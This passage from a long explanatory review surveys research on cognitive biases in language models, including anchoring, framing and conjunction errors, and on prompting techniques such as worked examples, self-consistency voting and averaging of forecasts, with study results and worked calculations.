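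Kraishan ran seven models from four families, so that each reasoning model had a comparison without reasoning. The comparison for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 was the same model with reasoning turned off. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3's reasoning version always reason, so each was compared with a related model. Each model answered each version of a scenario ten times at each setting, making 12,350 calls in total.

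The bias score introduced earlier also has a direction:

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_C is the average option chosen in the plain version, μ_T is the average in the manipulated version, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the direction people usually move is positive. On an 11-point scale, a high anchor that moves the average from option 5 to option 7 scores +0.2, and one that moves it to option 3 scores −0.2. Kraishan also reports the absolute score, because a model that moves in the unexpected direction is also reacting to something that should not matter.

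Reasoning did not help by that unsigned measure. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.275 and its comparison model 0.249, while the Qwen3 pair averaged 0.301 and 0.287. Across the four families, the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher, which could be due to chance. Bias also did not reliably fall in any model as the number of reasoning tokens rose.

The signed scores, averaged over all models and settings, differ greatly between biases.

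| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Same direction |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Opposite direction |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Opposite in all seven models, but uncertain |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Opposite in all seven models, but uncertain |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Opposite in all seven models, but uncertain |
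| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | No clear effect |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans. On an 11-point scale, a score of 0.163 means the anchor moved the average answer by about one and a half options. The results for confirmation and escalation count as uncertain even though their intervals exclude zero, because they failed a stricter test that counts only the five scenarios as independent evidence.

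The negative scores are harder to interpret. Kraishan suggests that training models to give "rational" answers may have pushed them past neutrality, and notes that someone who chose the highest average payoff would produce the same loss-aversion result. If the models did that, some of these shifts may be sensible choices. They would still count as bias, because the score is based on the assumption that both versions of a scenario deserve the same answer.

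In the anchoring scenarios, Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios and in five of the seven models. But the average reduction was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction adds only one line to the prompt, so it is worth trying, but most of the anchoring will probably remain.

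The study used only five scenarios per bias, so one odd scenario can change the average and a real effect can go undetected. Two of the reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also did little reasoning even under the highest ceiling. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote more, but they differ from their comparison models in more than reasoning. The study is a good reason not to assume that a reasoning model is less biased, but it cannot rule out that much longer reasoning would help.

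### Studies that found less anchoring or framing

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, found the least anchoring in reasoning models. In 60 of their 100 questions, the model has to compare a quantity with the anchor before estimating it. For example, it is asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The other 40 questions open with a statement containing an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican.

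For questions like the fjord one, the anchoring index is the gap between the median answers after high and low anchors, divided by the gap between the anchors. If anchors of 500 and 2,500 led to median answers of 1,000 and 1,900, the index would be 900 / 2,000 = 0.45. Experiments with people usually give 0.4 to 0.6. Huang and colleagues counted a question as anchored if the index was above 0.4 and the difference was statistically significant, and they used a similar rule for the irrelevant numbers.

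Qwen3 with reasoning on was anchored on 22% of the questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25%, compared with 27.3% for GPT-4o, 37% for GPT-4o mini and up to 60.5% for the smallest models. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o is about two questions, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o on the irrelevant numbers. The models also differ in size and training, and DeepSeek-R1 helped write the questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

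Huang and colleagues then tried to reduce anchoring in two small models without built-in reasoning. Asking the models to "think carefully and cautiously" slightly increased anchoring in both. A two-stage prompt, which had the model set out a standard for judging the question before answering, reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but left Qwen2.5 7B at about 40%. The content of the steps seems to matter, and a prompt that works on one model may not work on another.

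The evidence on framing is stronger. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on variations of 220 scenarios and scored each model's resistance to eight biases. A resistance of 0.8 means 20% of the answers showed the bias. The table compares ordinary models with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models of the same size and family.

| Family and size | Framing, ordinary | Framing, reasoning | Anchoring, ordinary | Anchoring, reasoning |
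|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.358 | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.613 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.365 | 0.826 | 0.703 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.602 | 0.865 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Llama 8B | 0.415 | 0.705 | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Llama 70B | 0.697 | 0.717 | 0.650 | 0.624 |

Resistance to framing rose sharply in every pair except the largest, while anchoring barely changed. One of the paper's examples suggests why. A patient has to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first surgeon has the higher success rate, at 89%. A model that writes out this step can solve the framing problem with arithmetic, but there is no similar calculation for how much to discount an anchor.

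These results conflict with Kraishan's less than they seem to. Knipper and colleagues counted an answer as biased only if it was skewed in the same direction as human answers, so a model that overcorrected could get a perfect score. On Kraishan's measure, the same model would get a large negative score.

Asking for steps also failed to prevent anchoring in older tests. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to answer 62 prediction questions, each with a relevant fact and a hint that was either low or high. For the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon, the fact was last Sunday's 68°F and the hint was another player's guess of 60°F or 76°F. The answers nearly always moved with the hint. Chain of thought and an instruction to ignore the hint were not enough to prevent this, and Lou and Sun recommend giving the model information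 from several sides instead. But another person's guess is weak evidence about the weather, so a small movement towards it may be reasonable, and no formula gives the right amount. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking for several estimates does not always reduce bias either.

### Two results from 2024 and what later models do

Two studies from 2024 raised the concern that reasoning steps can leave a model dependent on features of the prompt unrelated to the question. Both used models that are now old.

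In *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B a multiple-choice template with placeholder words instead of a question and answers, and measured how likely it was to name A, B, C or D. A and D were more likely than B and C. The model then answered about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test whose correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters. The researchers asked the model whether it believed each option was the most correct, and took the option with the highest probability of "Yes" as its answer.

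The letters' initial probabilities explained 68% of the variation in how often the model chose each letter when it answered without steps, and 93% when it used up to 100 tokens of step-by-step reasoning. With the reasoning, the model chose C almost every time and never chose D, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 35.6%. Guessing would give 25%.

Moore and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, in which the model settles on an answer early and then reasons in its favour. But the model tended to choose the letters that had been *less* likely at the start, which is the opposite of what confirmation bias would produce, and they had no explanation for this. The correlation also nearly vanished when they measured the initial probabilities with the same yes-or-no format as the test. It is safer to conclude that short reasoning made the model's choices depend more on the labels than that it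 drew the model towards likely answers.

Their remedy, APriCoT, asks for a separate chain of thought for each option, with a prompt such as "Let's evaluate choice B step by step". The model then judges that option from that chain alone. This cut the share explained by the letters to 35% and raised accuracy to 42.8%. The method needs at least four chains of thought per question and a fixed list of options, but users can easily apply the principle by hand if they ask the model to assess each option before asking it to choose.

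The other study is about conjunction problems. In the best-known one, Tversky and Kahneman describe Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and ask whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, but the first must be at least as likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

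Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote hundreds of new problems of this type for *A Peek into Token Bias* and changed details that do not affect the logic. If a model ignores such a detail, changing it should correct about as many answers as it spoils, but some changes mostly helped or mostly hurt. When the prompt included the Linda problem as a solved example, renaming her Bob in the example made every model do worse on the new problems. Replacing Taylor Swift with an unknown Lauren made models do better, presumably because they no longer drew on facts about the singer. The tests included prompts with and without chain of thought, and asking for steps did not remove the effect. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the models relied mostly on surface patterns.

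Early reasoning models did better, though not consistently. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) tested models on whether a woman with long hair and a colourful coat who is reading in a café is more likely to be an artist, or an artist who likes to read. GPT-4 and an ordinary Gemini model each got it wrong in all 20 attempts. OpenAI's o3-mini was right in 6 of 10 attempts and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking in all 10. When the same details appeared in a small table, o3-mini was right only 3 times, about the same as GPT-4o without reasoning, while the Gemini reasoning model again made no mistakes. The prompt asked for an answer without justification, so any benefit came from the models' own reasoning.

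This was one question asked repeatedly, so it is weak evidence about conjunction problems in general. Chadimová and colleagues also replaced suggestive phrases such as "colourful coat" with meaningless codes and neutrally described what each code stood for. GPT-4 answered this version correctly 10 times out of 10. A user who suspects that a vivid detail is driving an answer can try the same substitution.

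The order of options also still affected larger models' choices. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B chose the first option on opinion questions 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. Prompts designed to counter this bias greatly reduced it, but prompts of this kind lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgement scenarios from the benchmark that Kraishan used. None of these three models is a reasoning model, so it is unclear whether current reasoning models share the preference.

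### Forecasts

Forecasting is a harder test of reasoning without a formula, because the model has to decide which facts matter as well as how much weight to give them. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) compared several prompts on 200 questions, averaging the results over 14 models. Five prompts that asked for a direct answer had Brier scores of 0.246, 0.252, 0.261, 0.276 and 0.279. The best of these was barely better than always answering 50%, and the rest were worse. Four prompts that had the model reason first scored about the same as one another, which suggests that the choice of steps made little difference.

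*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested far more prompts. Its first study compared 38, including some based on research into human judgement. Its second study tried combinations of prompts, prompts from earlier papers and prompts generated by model developers' own tools, and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The results were similar, and the paper concludes that prompt engineering is unlikely to play a major role in improving forecasts. This is probably because a line of instructions doesn't change what the model knows or how well it weighs that knowledge, which are what a forecast mostly depends on.

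Built-in reasoning seems to help more than a request for steps. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models predicted which research ideas would turn out better. Qwen3 gained about five percentage points from reasoning, and GPT-5 improved as it reasoned more, though each increase helped less. For Llama 3.1, which has no built-in reasoning, a chain-of-thought prompt lowered accuracy from 30.02% to 27.38%.

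That last result may not be stable. On a separate set of questions, reasoning raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 12.8% to 36.3%. Scores this low probably mean the model often failed to give a usable answer, in which case some of the gain would come from better formatting, not better judgement. Training on the task made a much larger difference than adding reasoning steps did. On the same questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 63.4% after training to answer directly, and the best version trained to reason first reached 67.5%.

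More correct answers do not guarantee better probabilities. *System1-Arena* (2026), a test of decisions in 13 domains, gave four open models up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. (These scores cover all 13 domains and are not comparable with the forecasting scores above.)

Reasoning can make a model's answers more accurate but its probability estimates worse. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions directly, gets 70 right and states 70% confidence each time. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. After reasoning, it gets 76 right but states 99% confidence each time. Its score rises to about 0.24, which is worse, because the larger penalty for 24 confident mistakes outweighs the gain from six more correct answers. The reasoning helps someone who only needs a yes or no, but not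 someone who will use the probability to decide how much to spend on insurance.

Forecasting was the hardest domain for 25 of the 29 models that *System1-Arena* tested, and none got more than 61.6% of those questions right. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 81.1% across all domains.

### Is symbolic work the dividing line?

These results may be mixed because steps help mainly with symbolic work, such as arithmetic and formal logic. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) argued this in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought improved performance a lot on mathematics and logic and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

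In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where steps do harm by testing models on six psychology tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate. Models also did clearly worse with steps on three of them: learning a hidden pattern from examples, recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions. In the largest gap, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. Results on the other three tasks were mixed, so steps do not always hurt models on tasks where deliberation hurts people.

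The distinction fits much of the evidence on judgement. Answers to Jason's case improved once the prompt called for a computation, and the framing problem with the two surgeons needs only a subtraction. Anchoring offers nothing to calculate, and reasoning has done little to reduce it. But there are exceptions in both directions. Reasoning helped Qwen3 and GPT-5 predict which research ideas would succeed, a task that involves little symbolic work. And in *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it when the prompt contained one solved example. The paper attributes the drop to reasoning adding variation to the output format, which hurts more than reasoning helps when a task is already easy for the model.

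Weighing sources is a common non-symbolic task. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how strongly a source influenced three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, with reasoning on and off. Sources that described a plausible method had much more influence than sources with minimal detail, and they kept nearly all of it even when their numbers made no sense. Turning reasoning on did not correct this. The extra influence of a plausible presentation rose from 0.48 to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.11 to 0.24 for Qwen3, and fell slightly, from 0.35 to 0.33, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anyone who asks a model to weigh several reports should therefore check their numbers separately, even if the model has written a long comparison.

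## Adding worked examples to the prompt

Besides asking for steps, a user can put solved examples in the prompt. An example can supply an answer format, a method, or data about the case at hand, such as the outcomes of earlier patients at the same clinic. In experiments on probability and prediction, examples that supply data have helped a lot. There is much less evidence that current models need examples to learn a method. A badly chosen example also gives the model a wrong number to copy.

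### One example, with and without its steps

Suppose a user asks about the disease problem, with its 1% base rate, 90% detection rate and 10% false positives, and puts the solved example from the first section before it. That example has a 20% base rate, an 80% detection rate and 30% false positives. The user can show its solution in one of two ways:

- **Answer only:** 40%.
- **With steps:** True positives: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. False positives: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Posterior: 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.24) = 40%.

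The answer-only version shows that the reply should be a single percentage. It shows little about how to calculate it, because many rules turn these three numbers into 40%. For example, the model could halve the detection rate, which would give 45% for the disease problem instead of the correct 8.33%. It might also just repeat the 40% from the example.

The version with steps shows that the false positives belong in the calculation, but it also gives the model more numbers to copy. For the disease problem, a model that carried over the example's 20% base rate would compute 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69%. A less obvious flaw is that 0.8 appears twice in the example, first as the detection rate and then as the share of people without the condition. A model that read both as the detection rate would compute 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 9.1%, which is wrong but within the 0.01 margin that Nafar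 and colleagues used. Changing the example's detection rate to 70% removes the ambiguity.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports on a contest to find tasks where larger models do worse. It uses the term "spurious few-shot" for cases where a misleading pattern in the examples makes a model consistently give wrong answers.

Examples can also supply data. If the prompt lists 12 earlier patients who tested positive, one of whom was ill, the model can estimate the posterior as 1 in 12 without a formula. The estimate then depends heavily on which patients the user chooses. Showing two ill patients and two healthy ones for balance suggests a base rate of 50%, which would make the posterior 90%.

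Something similar may have happened in *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026). Examples lowered performance in 12 of 21 combinations of model and task. The largest drop was 26 percentage points, for Qwen 3 235B classifying the outcomes of court cases. The paper suggests that examples of rare outcomes may have distorted the model's prior for how common each outcome is, or that models may have picked up on particular legal phrases in the examples.

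### Similar problems or data from the same distribution

Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, compared examples that could teach only a format or method with examples that also contained data. They described a distribution to the model, such as a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and asked it to estimate the percentile of a value, estimate the probability that a value falls in a given range, or draw a random value. The test covered 12 types of distribution.

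Some prompts included examples from other distributions of the same type. One such example might be that 74.722 is at the 30th percentile of a normal distribution with a mean of 80. Other prompts included examples from the distribution in the question, such as 96.183 at its 35th percentile, 101.298 at its 55th and 106.802 at its 75th. Both kinds show the same format, so any difference in their effect comes mainly from the data. None of the examples included reasoning steps, and the prompts asked for only a number.

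Without examples, percentile estimates were off by an average of 14.9 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 16.5 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 25.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One example from the same distribution improved percentile estimates by 59%, probability estimates by 70% and random samples by 55%. Examples from other distributions of the same type helped less.

Paruchuri and colleagues also checked whether the model was merely copying the nearest example. For instance, the value 102.53 is at the 60th percentile of the distribution above. Copying the nearest example gives 55, while interpolating linearly between the two neighbouring examples gives 59.5. The model did better than copying would have, which suggests it was interpolating in some way.

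The results were similar for real data on health, finance and climate. When the prompt gave only a description of what the data measured, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's percentile estimates were off by a little over 10 points on average. When the prompt also gave a mean and standard deviation and told the model to assume a normal distribution, the average error fell to between 5.9 and 7.6 points, depending on the domain. For example, daily step counts had a mean of 8,367 and a standard deviation of 3,292, which puts 6,000 steps at about the 24th percentile. Three examples from the actual data reduced the error further. Asking for reasoning steps without examples did no better than the normal approximation, with errors of 6.5 to 10.5 points.

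Newer models are better at arithmetic than these older ones, but they can't work out how a particular dataset is distributed from arithmetic alone, so real data points should still be useful. A summary can also be misleading, and the normal approximation made estimates of household income worse because incomes are far from normally distributed.

### Coin flips as evidence

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compares telling a model a probability with showing it evidence for that probability. The researchers gave small open models prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and read the probability of heads directly from the output, so the models wrote no reasoning steps. With no other information, every model favoured heads.

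The researchers then stated the coin's bias in the prompt. Models without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the prompt put heads at 0% or 100%. Showing actual flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips brought the estimates much closer to the true bias, although they still didn't match it after 100.

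A current reasoning model is unlikely to ignore a stated base rate so completely, since these models do well on Bayesian problems that supply all the numbers. The result still suggests that examples contradicting a stated probability may shift a model's answer away from it.

The order of the flips mattered too. An ordinary Bayesian update counts every flip equally. Gupta and colleagues fitted a version that gives older flips less weight:

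α ← γα + 1 if the flip is heads (otherwise γα)

β ← γβ + 1 if the flip is tails (otherwise γβ)

The estimated probability of heads is α / (α + β). If γ is 1, all flips count equally, and smaller values make older flips lose weight faster. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version, which means a flip keeps 28% of its weight after ten more flips in the first model but only 10% after three more in the second.

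Favouring recent flips was partly sensible here, because the coin's probability of heads changed from 75% to 25% halfway through the sequence. It would be a mistake with a list of patients in no particular order. A user can test whether a model favours later examples by shuffling them and asking again.

### Predicting grades from misleading features

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that examples help reasoning models with judgements that have no formula. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, they looked for tasks on which models do worse when reasoning for longer. In one task, the model predicts a student's grade from 0 to 10 using information about the student's habits, including hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades, while several other features had little or none.

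The test used 500 students and prompts with 0, 8 or 16 examples. Each example gave the habits and actual grade of another student, picked at random. The researchers scored the predictions by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error.

Without examples, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when the prompt told them to use a larger reasoning budget, while Qwen3-32B became more accurate. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt left the length of reasoning to the models, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly became less accurate as they reasoned longer.

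With 8 or 16 examples, all nine models made smaller errors. Longer reasoning also stopped making predictions worse, except with o3-mini. In the reasoning traces, models looked for the students most similar to the one in question and used those students' grades as a guide.

Some of the improvement may come simply from the examples showing what a typical grade is. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered with the student's ID number instead of a grade, which an example could prevent just by showing the format. But the examples did more than that for Claude Opus 4. With 16 examples, its predictions stayed closely related to study hours however long it reasoned.

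### Do models still need to see the method?

There is little direct evidence on whether worked examples help with probability problems. On BLInD, adding three worked examples to a chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by only five percentage points. None of the studies covered here tests a current reasoning model on base-rate problems with and without worked examples, so the rest of the evidence comes from other kinds of reasoning.

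*Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a post on work by Yax and colleagues, suggests that worked examples mainly help weaker models. The researchers tested OpenAI models on versions of the Linda problem and on trick questions. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. Models from the middle of the GPT-3 series often gave the tempting answer. Showing them a solved problem or asking them to think step by step helped. ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose the correct answers without this help.

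Yax and colleagues conclude that people and models respond differently to such cues, and that the questions people find hardest are not always the hardest for models. The post gives no figures for these differences, but a teacher's experience of which examples help students is not a reliable guide to which will help a model.

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with conclusions drawn from generalisations that have exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples raised accuracy by 25% for Claude 3 Haiku and 16% for GPT-4o, but made little difference to most of the strongest models and lowered accuracy by 7% for Claude 3 Opus.

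In mathematics, part of the apparent benefit of examples came from the scoring. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common test software took the last number in a response as the answer. Models that had seen no examples often put their answer in a box, as the prompt asked, and the software marked some correct answers wrong. Once Cheng and colleagues fixed this, recent models such as the Qwen2.5 series did about as well or better without examples. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, which are older or weaker, still benefited from examples.

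Examples can also change individual answers while barely changing the overall score. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 questions wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight examples, but only 91 questions were wrong both times. A better answer on a single question is therefore very little evidence that an example helps.

### Examples for reasoning models

DeepSeek's researchers warned that examples might impair R1, their reasoning model. But *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that examples helped in most of its mathematics tests, which used smaller models derived from R1. A single example worked better than several, though even with five, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 42.3% to 79.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

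However, the models in this study may not have been working properly without examples. On a harder competition, the same 32-billion-parameter model solved 10% of the problems without examples and interrupted its reasoning with remarks such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per problem. With examples, it did so fewer than three times per problem and solved 43.3%. On MATH, many responses to prompts without examples contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. The examples may have got the models to reason normally rather than taught them mathematics. With examples, the 8-billion-parameter version's score on the harder competition fell from 36.7% to 23.3%.

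*Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of everyday situations, found that worked examples lowered accuracy for nearly all models. A later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules of the situation. Since the model already solved every problem, examples could not improve its score but could still distract it.

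### Choosing examples by uncertainty

A user with many unsolved questions has to decide which to turn into examples. ZEUS, a method from Kumar, Mendke and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Chain of Thought Prompting via Uncertainty-Guided Strategy Selection*, makes this choice by measuring how much a model's answers vary. The model answers each question 15 times, with different instructions, different wordings of the question and some randomness. The uncertainty is the entropy of the answers:

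u = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of responses that give a particular answer. If 12 of 15 responses to a question give the answer "40%" and the other three give "80%", the uncertainty is −(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) = 0.50. If all 15 agree, it is zero. ZEUS keeps the questions whose uncertainty falls within a chosen range, groups them by similarity and takes one from each group, along with the model's own solution.

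The best difficulty range for the examples depended on the model. GPT-4o did worst with the easiest examples on three of four datasets, while an older GPT-3 model did worst with the hardest ones on three of four. None of the datasets required the models to give probabilities. Nobody checks the model's solutions either, and a model is more likely to be wrong on questions it is uncertain about. For a base-rate problem, the user can catch these errors by checking each solution with Bayes' rule.

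### When to add examples, how many and what to check

With a current reasoning model, it makes sense to start without examples. If the only problem is the format, a plain instruction such as "reply with a percentage to one decimal place" is safer than an example, because it contains no number that could be mistaken for part of the problem. If the model keeps using the wrong method, one worked example is worth trying next. Worked examples can also tie the answer more closely to the written reasoning, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

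Real data about the case at hand is worth including whenever the user has it. Paruchuri and colleagues found that one to three data points were enough to make a large difference, and Gema and colleagues used 8 or 16. Neither study establishes the best number for other tasks. It matters more that the examples are drawn at random from the relevant population, or at least include each outcome about as often as it really occurs. If that isn't possible, the user should state the true base rate and explain that the examples don't reflect it.

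Faulty examples barely lowered accuracy in one experiment on decoding ciphers, but copying from an example is a particular risk in probability problems because they contain several numbers of the same kind. The simplest check is to change the numbers in a solved example, correct its solution to match, and ask the original question again. If the example given with the disease problem now ends in 25% instead of 40%, the model's answer should still be 8.33%. When examples supply data for the question, the answer should change if the data changes, but not if the same cases appear in a different order. Repeating these checks after a model update is also useful, since Yax and colleagues found that the performance of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed within a few months.

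## Sampling several answers and combining them

Because a model's answers to the same prompt vary, a user can ask several times and combine the results. This removes some of the random error in a single answer, but errors the model makes every time remain and can look like a consensus.

### How a vote works

The procedure for self-consistency has four steps:

1. Write a prompt that asks for a chain of thought and a final answer in a fixed form, such as "The answer is X".
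2. Send it several times in separate conversations, with the temperature above zero. This setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the likeliest one.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the rest.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, the method returns the answer a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where aᵢ is the answer from chain i and 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if aᵢ matches a and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues compared this with a single chain that always used the most likely token. The method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions. Giving more weight to chains to which the model assigned a higher probability did not improve on a plain count.

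Suppose each chain has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, independently of the others. A majority of five is right if at least three chains are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 68.3%

If each chain has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives 31.7%. With 25 chains, the result rises to 84.6% in the 60% case and falls to 15.4% in the 40% case. Voting favors the answer the model gives most often, so it helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong.

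With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the votes. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, each of those gets about 10%, and a vote over many samples will return the correct answer. If it always makes the same mistake, that wrong answer gets 60% and wins. Base-rate problems carry this risk because they have a tempting wrong answer, such as "90%" in the disease problem.

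### When the mistakes agree

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models without built-in reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct answer, compared with a single sample, on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because accuracy on a few questions rose by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points. Bahuguna also counted every loss, however small. If a single sample is right 5% of the time and the vote is never right, the question counts as harmed, although the user loses very little. The result mainly shows that voting can raise the average score without helping on a particular question.

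Reasoning models are wrong less often, but their mistakes are more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, so that nothing else about the model changed. Each version answered every question eight times. Althoubi then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, were identical:

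C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of times wrong answer a occurs. If six of eight answers to the disease problem are wrong, four of them 90% and two 0.9%, C is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5) = 0.47.

This figure was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. For the larger model on one mathematics set, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. But reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out on that mathematics set, where voting closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score with or without reasoning.

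Polling different models does not guarantee independent mistakes either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which model is right.

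### Combining numbers

Voting works for categories such as "yes" and "no", or for a short list of options, but not for probability estimates, which rarely match exactly. Suppose five forecasts of an election result are 62%, 65%, 68%, 90% and 90%. A vote returns 90%, although three forecasts are far below it. The median is 68% and the mean is 75%, and both take all five forecasts into account.

The mean is a poor way to combine answers when most chains reach the exact answer and a few are badly wrong. The five answers to the disease problem in the first section were 8.33%, 90%, 8.33%, 0.9% and 8.33%. Their mean is 23.2%, which matches none of them. Their median is 8.33%, the correct answer.

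For forecasts, averaging has a mathematical guarantee. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give it as an identity. For forecasts p₁ to pₙ with mean p̄, and an outcome y of 0 or 1:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the Brier score of the mean forecast. The last term cannot be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the individual forecasts on average. If two forecasts are 60% and 90% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their mean, 75%, scores 0.0625. The mean can still score worse than the best individual forecast, as it does here against the 90% forecast.

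Some systems instead average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more influence to forecasts near 0% or 100%. For example, the ordinary mean of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 90.9%. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the guarantee does not hold for log-odds averaging, which does not consistently beat the ordinary mean.

### How much error an average removes

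Estimates from one model tend to err in the same direction on a given question, since they come from the same training and the same prompt. Suppose each of n estimates has variance s² and each pair has correlation r. Their sum has variance ns² + n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but the first part stays at s²r. More samples can never remove it.

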